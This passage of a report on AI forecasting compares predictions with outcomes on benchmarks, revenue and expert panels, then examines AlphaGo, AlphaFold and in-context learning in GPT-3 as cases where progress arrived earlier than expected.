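| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
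| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect partly because of a coincidence of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had responded before the announcement. People who responded afterwards forecast somewhat too high, so the pooled median of 40% fell between one group's underestimate and the other's overestimate.

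Out-of-date starting points affected other answers. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45%. That could account for part of the 20-point miss. Epoch AI also blames respondents who thought the test was hard and didn't look at the trend, and others who thought companies would not publish high hacking scores, to avoid scrutiny.

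On SWE-bench Verified, the outdated figure was, if anything, too high a starting point for extrapolation. AI Digest did not count o3's 71.7% because, it said, the score allowed five attempts at each problem. Scores also had limited room to rise. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise in the cybersecurity rating and 65% for autonomy, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise from "medium" to "high" for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts this as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard. However, OpenAI had replaced its rating system in the meantime, and AI Digest had earlier expected to leave the question unresolved. Even if the answer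 is yes, the surprise is only 1.7 bits. Epoch AI's stronger point is that respondents gave a mistaken reason for their forecasts, which was that models couldn't help non-experts much.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off for revenue. They tended to assume that revenue would double or triple in a year, starting from a figure that was several months old. Tripling a better starting estimate of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Many respondents also gave 80% confidence ranges, and 87% of those ranges contained the result for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue.

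### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month. Most of the questions concern 2030 or later, but a few of the panel's forecasts have already proved wrong in an informative way.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. Todd, who had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

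The test is small, however. As one reader of the institute's post noted, the hard set had 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The four leading models before that had solved only one each (7%), but between them they had solved three. Going from three to five is progress, but less than the rise from 7% to 33% suggests.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon followed the same pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the panel's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos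 model. Todd had forecast six hours and in October thought that was on track.

Todd had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it had nearly reached that level by September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also forecast slower progress on open mathematics than occurred. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If that probability is spread evenly over the years, it implies only a 4% or 5% chance by September 2026, the date of the apparent solution.

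Forecasts of revenue and use were also too low, but by a smaller margin. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd judges they were right.

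Forecasts for the end of 2026, like the survey forecasts graded in 2023, can be shown to be too low before their date arrives, but not too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still turn out too high.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasts are much more aggressive than any panel's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened and put real progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

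Those percentages depend on how the authors averaged. They grouped the predictions by type and averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors also graded themselves, although the result was not very flattering.

The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's market valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI was speeding up AI research by less than predicted. Growth in computing was mostly on pace. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the central forecast from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

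Revenue, however, exceeded even this scenario's forecast. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a forecast of $18 billion. The gap had widened by September 2026, when the scenario forecast annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company and Anthropic's was about $65 billion, by Todd's figures.

A scenario also differs slightly from a forecast. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the outcome its authors thought most likely, which comes earlier than their median date. If delays can be very long but the speed of progress is limited, the most likely date will be earlier than the median, and events should happen after that date more often than not.

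### Which forecasters did better

The direction of the error depends heavily on the forecaster. Superforecasters in 2022 greatly underestimated AI progress, the AI 2025 respondents were close on most benchmarks, and *AI 2027* overestimated progress. Selecting only one of these groups could therefore support the claim that experts underestimate AI or the opposite claim.

The two most bullish sets of forecasts, from the AI 2025 respondents and *AI 2027*, were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on revenue. General optimism can't explain both errors. The overlap is small, and the two groups share a social circle and probably many assumptions, but comparing errors within a group is a better way to look for clustering than comparing one group's averages with another's.

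Forecasters' short-run accuracy seems to have little to do with their longer-term views about AI. AI 2025 respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. In the XPT, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. The gap between experts and superforecasters also varies, since on LEAP the two groups usually give similar answers.

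### Extrapolating the trend

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

Grace and colleagues gave reasons to expect this in 2017. They argued that although single breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over longer periods, and so have some measures of AI performance. But the XPT result is weaker support than it seems, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

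For AI benchmarks, everything depends on which trend one continues. Before Minerva, the published record on MATH was flat at about 7%, so a trend line would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. On FrontierMath it would have done well, but only on the right scale. Todd admits to having treated a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial when it is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. One standard way to allow for this is to extrapolate the logarithm of the odds:

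log-odds = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

where s is the share of problems solved. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Continuing that rise in percentage points gives about 68% for September 2026. Continuing it in log-odds gives about 89%, much closer to the actual 94%. This is a calculation in hindsight from two points, so it shows how much the scale matters and little more.

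Respondents who expected revenue to keep growing at the rate they had seen still forecast far too low, because growth sped up. In early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, Todd made a similar mistake by forecasting roughly halfway between the old trend and the new one.

In the table, "low" means forecasters expected less than happened, and "high" means they expected more. The Steinhardt column covers only the first year. Physical work has no row because none of the six gradings includes a result for it.

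| Kind of question | Metaculus | Steinhardt | XPT | AI 2025 | LEAP and Todd | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks as one group | Low | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mathematics | – | Low | Low | Close | Low | – |
| Language | – | Low | Low | – | – | – |
| Images and video | – | Video slightly low; robustness slightly high | – | – | – | – |
| Code and computer use | – | – | – | RE-Bench close; OSWorld low; SWE-bench high | Low | SWE-bench high; time horizon close or high |
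| Dangerous abilities | – | – | – | Hacking low; weapons low, but disputed | – | – |
| Computing and research papers | High | – | Training cost low | – | – | Mostly close |
| Revenue | – | – | – | Low | Low | Slightly low |
| Other real-world effects | Economic indicators slightly high | – | – | Public concern high | Use at work low; output and jobs close | Valuation high |
| Climate technology | – | – | High | – | – | – |

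## Go and protein folding: known problems solved early

Go and protein folding were famous problems that researchers had worked on for decades, and each had a score that showed how good the best programs were. The surprise was how early AI solved them. The evidence about what people expected is thinner than in the surveys and tournaments, because it comes from individual specialists who answered a reporter's question or wrote a blog post, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agreed.

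### What people expected in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Go became the obvious next target for AI in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. That year the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer".

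Experts had good reasons to be pessimistic about Go. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who worked on the Go program Fuego, explained them in 2014 in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* A chess player has about 40 possible moves each turn. A Go player can have more than 250, and a game lasts about 350 moves, so a program can't look far ahead by checking every possibility. The harder problem is judging who is winning. A chess program can add up the value of the pieces, but a single stone in Go is worth little, and its value depends on the rest of the board.

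By 2014 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search instead of evaluating positions. This method plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this as often as time allows. If random play after move A leads to a win 73% of the time, and after move B only 54%, then A is probably better. The program spends more of its simulations on promising moves but still tries neglected ones. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest winning percentage, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are better evidence than 7 in 10.

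Programs improved quickly after researchers adopted this approach around 2005. Fuego beat a world-class player on a small board in 2009, and Crazy Stone later beat a top professional on the full board with a head start of four stones. But progress had slowed by 2014. When a reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, how long it would take a machine to win without a head start, he said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions.

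Others had given shorter estimates. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage (2016) drew attention to two, by Hiroshi Yamashita and Michael Bowling. The actual wait in the table ends in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | 100 years or more | 19 years | 0.19 or less |
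| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer | 2007 | About 10 years | 9 years | 0.9 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, extrapolating the trend in Go programs | 2011 | 4 years | 5 years | 1.25 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | About 10 years | 2 years | 0.2 |
| Michael Bowling, developer of a poker AI | 2015 | 5 years at most | 1 year | Within the limit |

Hsu and Yamashita were nearly right, so not every expert expected a long wait. Coulom had written one of the strongest programs, yet his estimate was much worse than the two older estimates. He may have given too much weight to the slow progress of the previous few years. Expectations had also been shifting. Schaeffer said in 2014 that ten years earlier he had not expected a computer to beat the best players in his lifetime, but that he now found it plausible that one soon would.

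### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the tree search but guided it with two neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, called them the policy network and the value network. DeepMind built and used them in four steps:

1. The policy network learned to predict the next move in a large collection of games from KGS, a server where people play Go online.
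2. It then played against itself, and further training made winning moves more likely.
3. The value network learned from 30 million games of self-play to look at a position and estimate who would win.
4. During a match, the policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves and the value network judged the positions they led to. AlphaGo combined these judgements with the results of simulated games.

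DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network to estimate the result of a game from a given position. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, the training took a week on 50 graphics chips and produced the first strong evaluator of Go positions, which people had thought impossible. Schaeffer and his co-authors had recommended skipping evaluation altogether.

Silver and colleagues found that the networks could match the best existing tree-search programs without any lookahead search.

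*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced in January 2016 that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. Lee Sedol still thought he could beat AlphaGo, but one AI researcher said in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) that superhuman play now seemed "quite likely" to be within reach. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1.

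### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Silver and colleagues described the win over Fan as a feat that people had thought was "at least a decade away". Brundage disputed this shortly before the match with Lee. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go and suspected that the ten-year figure came from a few selected remarks. About a year earlier, specialists at a game AI gathering had generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort.

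Elo ratings give a better measure of the jump than anyone's impressions. The difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 800 means winning 99%.

The older part of the trend is unreliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites Go programmer David Fotland's warning that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no proper ratings. Later results on the KGS Go server are better evidence. The program Zen reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, by 2011, and progress then slowed. It sped up again in the months before DeepMind's announcement, when other programmers also began using neural networks. A program from one or two researchers at Facebook gained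 two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. AlphaGo, by then at a low professional level, was still well ahead, but by less than a comparison with older programs would suggest.

Brundage argued that much of the remaining gap came from computing power. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, while he could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, its rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and the older Zen. DeepMind had also put 15 to 20 people on the project.

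But hardware doesn't fully explain AlphaGo's strength. AlphaGo was well ahead of Crazy Stone and Zen even on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Facebook's program still played at amateur level with 64 graphics chips, though it used fewer ordinary processors.

Later results also make the method look more important than it did in early 2016. Brundage had written that AlphaGo would be more impressive if it could learn from self-play alone. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0 after three days of training and with less computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

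Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, stressed the opposite point. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that AlphaGo contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go performance. The two views can be reconciled because Brundage was asking how much progress DeepMind had made for its effort, while Yudkowsky was asking how much stronger the result was. Coulom's forecast was about when a machine would win, on any hardware, so Brundage's argument explains the error but doesn't make the forecast correct.

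The jump may also have looked smoother inside DeepMind. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the version in the 2016 paper as v13 and the version that played Lee as v18. If those numbers count real revisions, DeepMind's staff saw many more steps than the two that outsiders saw.

Brundage then tested his own advice to extend measured trends instead of trusting intuition. He extrapolated scores on a set of Atari video games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional game tester. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017, and it reached 434%. But in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage pointed out that the winning system used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best system with resources comparable to theirs scored 223%, so the trend stayed on schedule only because of the extra computing power.

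### Protein folding and its contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which strongly affects what the protein does in the body. Biologists can measure the shape in a laboratory, but they had long wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence alone.

They test their methods in a contest held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet released, and the teams predict them blind. The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100:

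GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, once the two shapes are lined up. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. Random predictions score about 20. A score of about 50 means the overall shape is roughly right, about 70 means it is accurate, and scores above 90 also require the fine details to be right.

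For about ten years before the 2012 contest, the best scores on proteins with unfamiliar shapes hardly moved. They then began to rise because researchers found a way to infer the shapes of proteins from their evolution. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often leads over time to a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species can show which parts of the chain are close together.

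DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with AlphaFold. Earlier methods had mostly predicted whether two amino acids were in contact. AlphaFold predicted a probability for each possible distance between them, turned those probabilities into a smooth function, and adjusted the protein's shape to minimize it. The best average score rose from about 40 in 2016 to about 58 in 2018, according to *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018).

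Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered the same contest with his own method, called this roughly "two CASPs in one" in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He estimated that AlphaFold had improved on the previous best by 1.8 times the recent average, while the second-placed group had improved by almost exactly the average. He wrote that if AlphaFold's faster pace continued, scores might reach about 85 in four years, and people could then call the problem solved for overall shape. But he saw no real reason to assume the pace would continue and thought some people had left the contest too optimistic. The team behind Foldit, an online protein-folding game, also judged in its post *AlphaFold* that the problem was still far from solved.

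### AlphaFold 2

In the 2020 contest, by contrast, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

The 92.4 is a median over all targets, while the 58 from 2018 is an average over the hardest ones, so comparing them overstates the gain between contests. Comparing methods within the 2020 contest is fairer. AlQuraishi (2020) noted in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 on some proteins for which the next-best method scored 20, no better than chance. By the organisers' measure, the targets were also harder than in the previous few contests. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of those were for proteins that may have no fixed shape, and three were for proteins that are part of a larger complex, which AlphaFold 2 did not try to model.

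DeepMind revealed little about its method at first, so AlQuraishi pieced together the main steps from its presentation:

1. AlphaFold 2 collects related protein sequences, as earlier methods did, but keeps the full sequences instead of boiling them down to statistics about pairs of amino acids.
2. It repeatedly works out which of those sequences are useful and refines its estimate of how the parts of the protein fit together.
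3. It turns that estimate into positions in three-dimensional space and improves them over several rounds.
4. It also uses the measured shapes of similar proteins, where they exist.

AlphaFold 2 is trained as a single system, so training can use errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier step. In the first AlphaFold, a neural network learned to predict distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then worked out the protein's shape from them.

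AlQuraishi was surprised even after hearing that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved. He had assumed this meant a median score of about 80. When he learned the real figure, he wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid."

The size of this error depends on which forecast is scored. In 2018 he wrote that accurate overall shapes might be four years away, and they took two, a ratio error of 0.5. He also recalled privately expecting that scores above 90 for most targets would take another ten years. That would be a ratio of 0.2, the same as Coulom's for Go, but he never wrote it down, and people sometimes misremember their old expectations.

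The longer estimate at least matches the trend at the time. If AlphaFold's 18-point gain was 1.8 times the average, the average gain was ten points per contest. At that pace, the best score on hard targets would have risen from 40 in 2016 to 90 in 2026.

### What stayed unsolved

People use "protein folding" for several problems, and AlphaFold 2 solved only one of them. It predicted the final shape of a single chain. It did not predict how several proteins fit together, how a protein moves between shapes, or how the chain folds into its final shape.

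AlQuraishi expected complexes of several proteins to be easier to predict than single chains had been, because he thought the main scientific difficulty was over and the rest was engineering. Results so far support this. DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold for complexes in 2021, and AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules.

He was much less sure when anyone would solve the folding process itself, and said it might take five, ten or a hundred years. There was almost no experimental data to check predictions against, and no agreed measure of success. Without a score like GDT, forecasters will struggle to say whether progress on this problem is early or late, and anyone who announces a solution will have trouble proving it.

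AlQuraishi also doubted that AlphaFold 2 would change drug discovery in the short term. Chemists usually need the shape of a protein with a drug molecule attached, often with an error of less than an ångström, and AlphaFold 2 provided neither the attached molecule nor that accuracy. Even perfect predictions would help mainly in the early stages of drug discovery, before its main costs.

### Was it the newcomer or the task?

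In both cases, DeepMind entered a field whose members were predicting future progress from their own past progress. The protein contests show this most clearly, because the other teams progressed about as expected. The runner-up in 2018 made an ordinary gain. In 2020, AlQuraishi thought his old forecast for 2022 looked about right for the next-best group, though it was far off for DeepMind.

This comparison is imperfect because other groups had learned from the first AlphaFold by 2020. It is even harder to say what would have happened in Go without DeepMind. Zen and Facebook's program were improving so quickly by early 2016 that Coulom's ten-year forecast might have been too long anyway.

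The newcomer explanation also needs qualifying, because DeepMind was an outsider as an organisation but its teams included insiders. David Silver and Aja Huang, who led the work on AlphaGo, had long experience of computer Go. David Jones, who had helped develop one of the earlier protein-folding methods based on evolution, co-wrote *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues), which describes the first AlphaFold. Others also knew the main ideas. Jinbo Xu, an academic researcher, had published a method that predicted distances between amino acids only weeks before the 2018 results.

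A larger team doesn't explain the protein result either. DeepMind's team of 15 to 20 was unusually large for Go, since only a handful of people worked on Go programs. But in 2018 a DeepMind team of about ten beat dozens of academic groups working on protein structure, which had perhaps a few hundred researchers in total. Computing power helped, though AlQuraishi did not think the amount used to train AlphaFold 2 was surprising for this kind of problem.

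He put more weight on how the work was organised. Academic groups kept their methods secret until each contest ended, so they shared what they had learned only every two years. He believed that Xu's distances and the runner-up's folding software might together have rivalled AlphaFold in 2018, but the two groups were competing and nobody combined their work. DeepMind's researchers could share ideas all the time, and they had professional software engineers, whom university labs mostly lacked. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's advantage came from good ideas and half from engineering.

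The kind of task still matters because it affects which problems attract a team like DeepMind. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said that the company likes well-defined problems with clear objectives and measures. A game of Go has a definite winner, and a program can play unlimited practice games. Protein folding had a public ranking every two years and a large archive of measured protein shapes. Clear scores helped DeepMind decide where to compete, and they may speed up progress in other ways too.

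These two cases can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both problems had a clear score and both attracted DeepMind. Angry Birds and StarCraft 2 add a little evidence. Both took longer than respondents to the AI Impacts surveys predicted, even though both games have a clear winner or score. Apparently only StarCraft 2 attracted a strong newcomer, DeepMind, so neither a clear score nor a newcomer guarantees an early result.

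Forecasters can allow for newcomers by splitting the question in two:

P(solved) = P(entry) × P(solved if a strong team enters) + P(no entry) × P(solved otherwise)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing field has a 5% chance of solving a problem within two years and a strong new team would have a 50% chance. A forecaster who ignores newcomers gives 5%, so a solution is a surprise of 4.3 bits. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that such a team enters gives 18.5%, which reduces the surprise to 2.4 bits. For protein folding, the chance of entry should have been put higher than 30%. In October 2017, more than a year before the first AlphaFold results, Hassabis named it as a problem he wanted to tackle (Future of Life Institute, *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Assistance*, 2017).

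## In-context learning: abilities nobody had asked about

Nobody seems to have guessed in public when language models would become capable of in-context learning, the ability to perform a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt. A few people had made such guesses about Go and protein folding. The AI Impacts surveys covered tasks one at a time. One of the milestones closest to in-context learning, playing a random computer game after ten minutes of practice, involved fast learning, but only in games. No milestone described a single system that could do translation, arithmetic and word puzzles from a few typed examples.

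### A task in four lines

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and predicts how it continues. Suppose the prompt is:

```
dog → chien
bread → pain
window → fenêtre
butter →
```

A capable model will continue with *beurre*. The prompt mentions neither French nor translation, so the three pairs are the only clue to the task. If the words on the right were Spanish, the model would continue with *mantequilla*, and if they were the English words in capitals, with *BUTTER*.

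In-context learning does not change a model's parameters, the internal numbers that are set in training and determine its output. In 2020, the usual way to give a model a new skill was fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters and typically needs thousands of examples or more. In-context learning needs only a handful, and its effect ends with the prompt.

### What GPT-3 could do

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest was GPT-3. They tested the models with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. The translation scores below measure overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

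| Task for GPT-3 | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from inside a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The French score was in the range of systems trained specifically on translation, although 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English. Translation out of English was much weaker. GPT-3 also added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time. It had probably not memorised the answers, because a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions.

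GPT-3 could also write convincing news articles. Brown and colleagues showed people short articles and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers were right 86% of the time with articles from a deliberately bad model, but only 52% of the time with articles from GPT-3, barely better than guessing.

Across 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily with model size, and scores with many examples rose faster. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, adding examples cut the smallest model's performance by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%. Anyone who had tested only a small model could reasonably have concluded that examples hurt performance.

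### Who saw it coming

GPT-3's 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and could already translate a little between French and English, even though OpenAI had tried to filter other languages out of its training text and left only ten megabytes of French. But its results without fine-tuning were mostly poor. It correctly answered 4% of the questions on one test of factual knowledge, while GPT-3 later answered 30% when given examples in its prompt.

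Researchers in meta-learning had also spent years training systems on many small tasks so that the systems would learn new ones quickly. Some of those systems adapted without changing their parameters, as GPT-3 does. But OpenAI did not have to assemble a collection of tasks, because ordinary text already contains lists of translations, worked sums and questions with answers. A model that gets good at predicting text has to get good at continuing these.

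Some people did expect large gains from scale. The GPT-3 paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and Ilya Sutskever with arguing early for building one. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would also improve with scale, and trained GPT-3 partly to test this. Others had seen a gain of only 1.5% on the LAMBADA benchmark from doubling model size, and argued in 2020 that making hardware and data many times larger was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the LAMBADA record by 18 points.

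*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a later workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. This is decent evidence of surprise, but there was no earlier forecast to score it against. ChatGPT, by contrast, met several survey milestones within months of the 2022 survey, which had recorded when respondents expected them to be met.

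### How it works

Researchers have a partial explanation of in-context learning. It starts with attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier in the text into the prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Two heads in successive layers can together complete a repeated pattern. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the arrangement, which works roughly like this:

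1. The first head attaches to each token a record of the token just before it.
2. When a token A appears for the second time, the second head, the induction head, finds the place where the record reads "A came before".
3. It copies the token at that place, B, and makes B more likely as the next prediction.

If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head favours "sat". This rule can't produce *beurre*, which appears nowhere in the prompt. But *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying, and that this includes large models.

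*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the role of induction heads directly by switching them off. This reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on made-up sequences. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. But predicting made-up sequences is close to what induction heads obviously do, so the result is less informative about translation.

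Another explanation is that a model carries out a learning algorithm during the forward pass, which is a single run through its layers. Simple arithmetic shows that this is possible. Suppose the prompt gives example inputs xᵢ with answers yᵢ, and each answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in its input. Gradient descent, the standard training method, could start with all the weights at zero and adjust them once to reduce the error on the examples. With a step of size η, its prediction for a new input x would then be:

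prediction = η × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The sum combines the examples' answers, giving more weight to examples that are similar to the new input. A simplified attention head can compute this sum directly, so a model can do the equivalent of a training step without changing its parameters. This doesn't establish whether GPT-3 does anything similar in the butter example.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training. They suspected that this varied by task. Knowledge of French must come from training, while removing stray symbols from words looks more like a skill learned from the prompt.

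In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, for a simplified model and task, the training time needed for induction heads to form grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt twice as long takes about four times as much training. Forecasters would want this sort of result, but it covers a toy system and came five years after GPT-3.

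### Are sudden abilities unpredictable?

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the overall performance of large models is predictable but their performance on individual tasks is not. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power, but its scores on particular tasks can jump. Accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% for models with under 6 billion parameters, 8% for a model with 13 billion, and 80% for GPT-3. The paper compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

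Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that a language model accepts any text, so whole areas of ability can stay unknown until someone happens to type the right prompt. One company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues found that language models could work as simple recommendation systems, and that larger models did this better, though nobody had built them for that purpose.

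Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which larger models had an ability that smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their most instructive case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, suspected this was because it reads text in one direction only, and suggested building a large model that reads in both. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change, so their guess about the cause was reasonable but wrong.

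The thresholds aren't fixed, however. Wei and colleagues report that training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with around 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got the same benefit from much smaller models of a different type.

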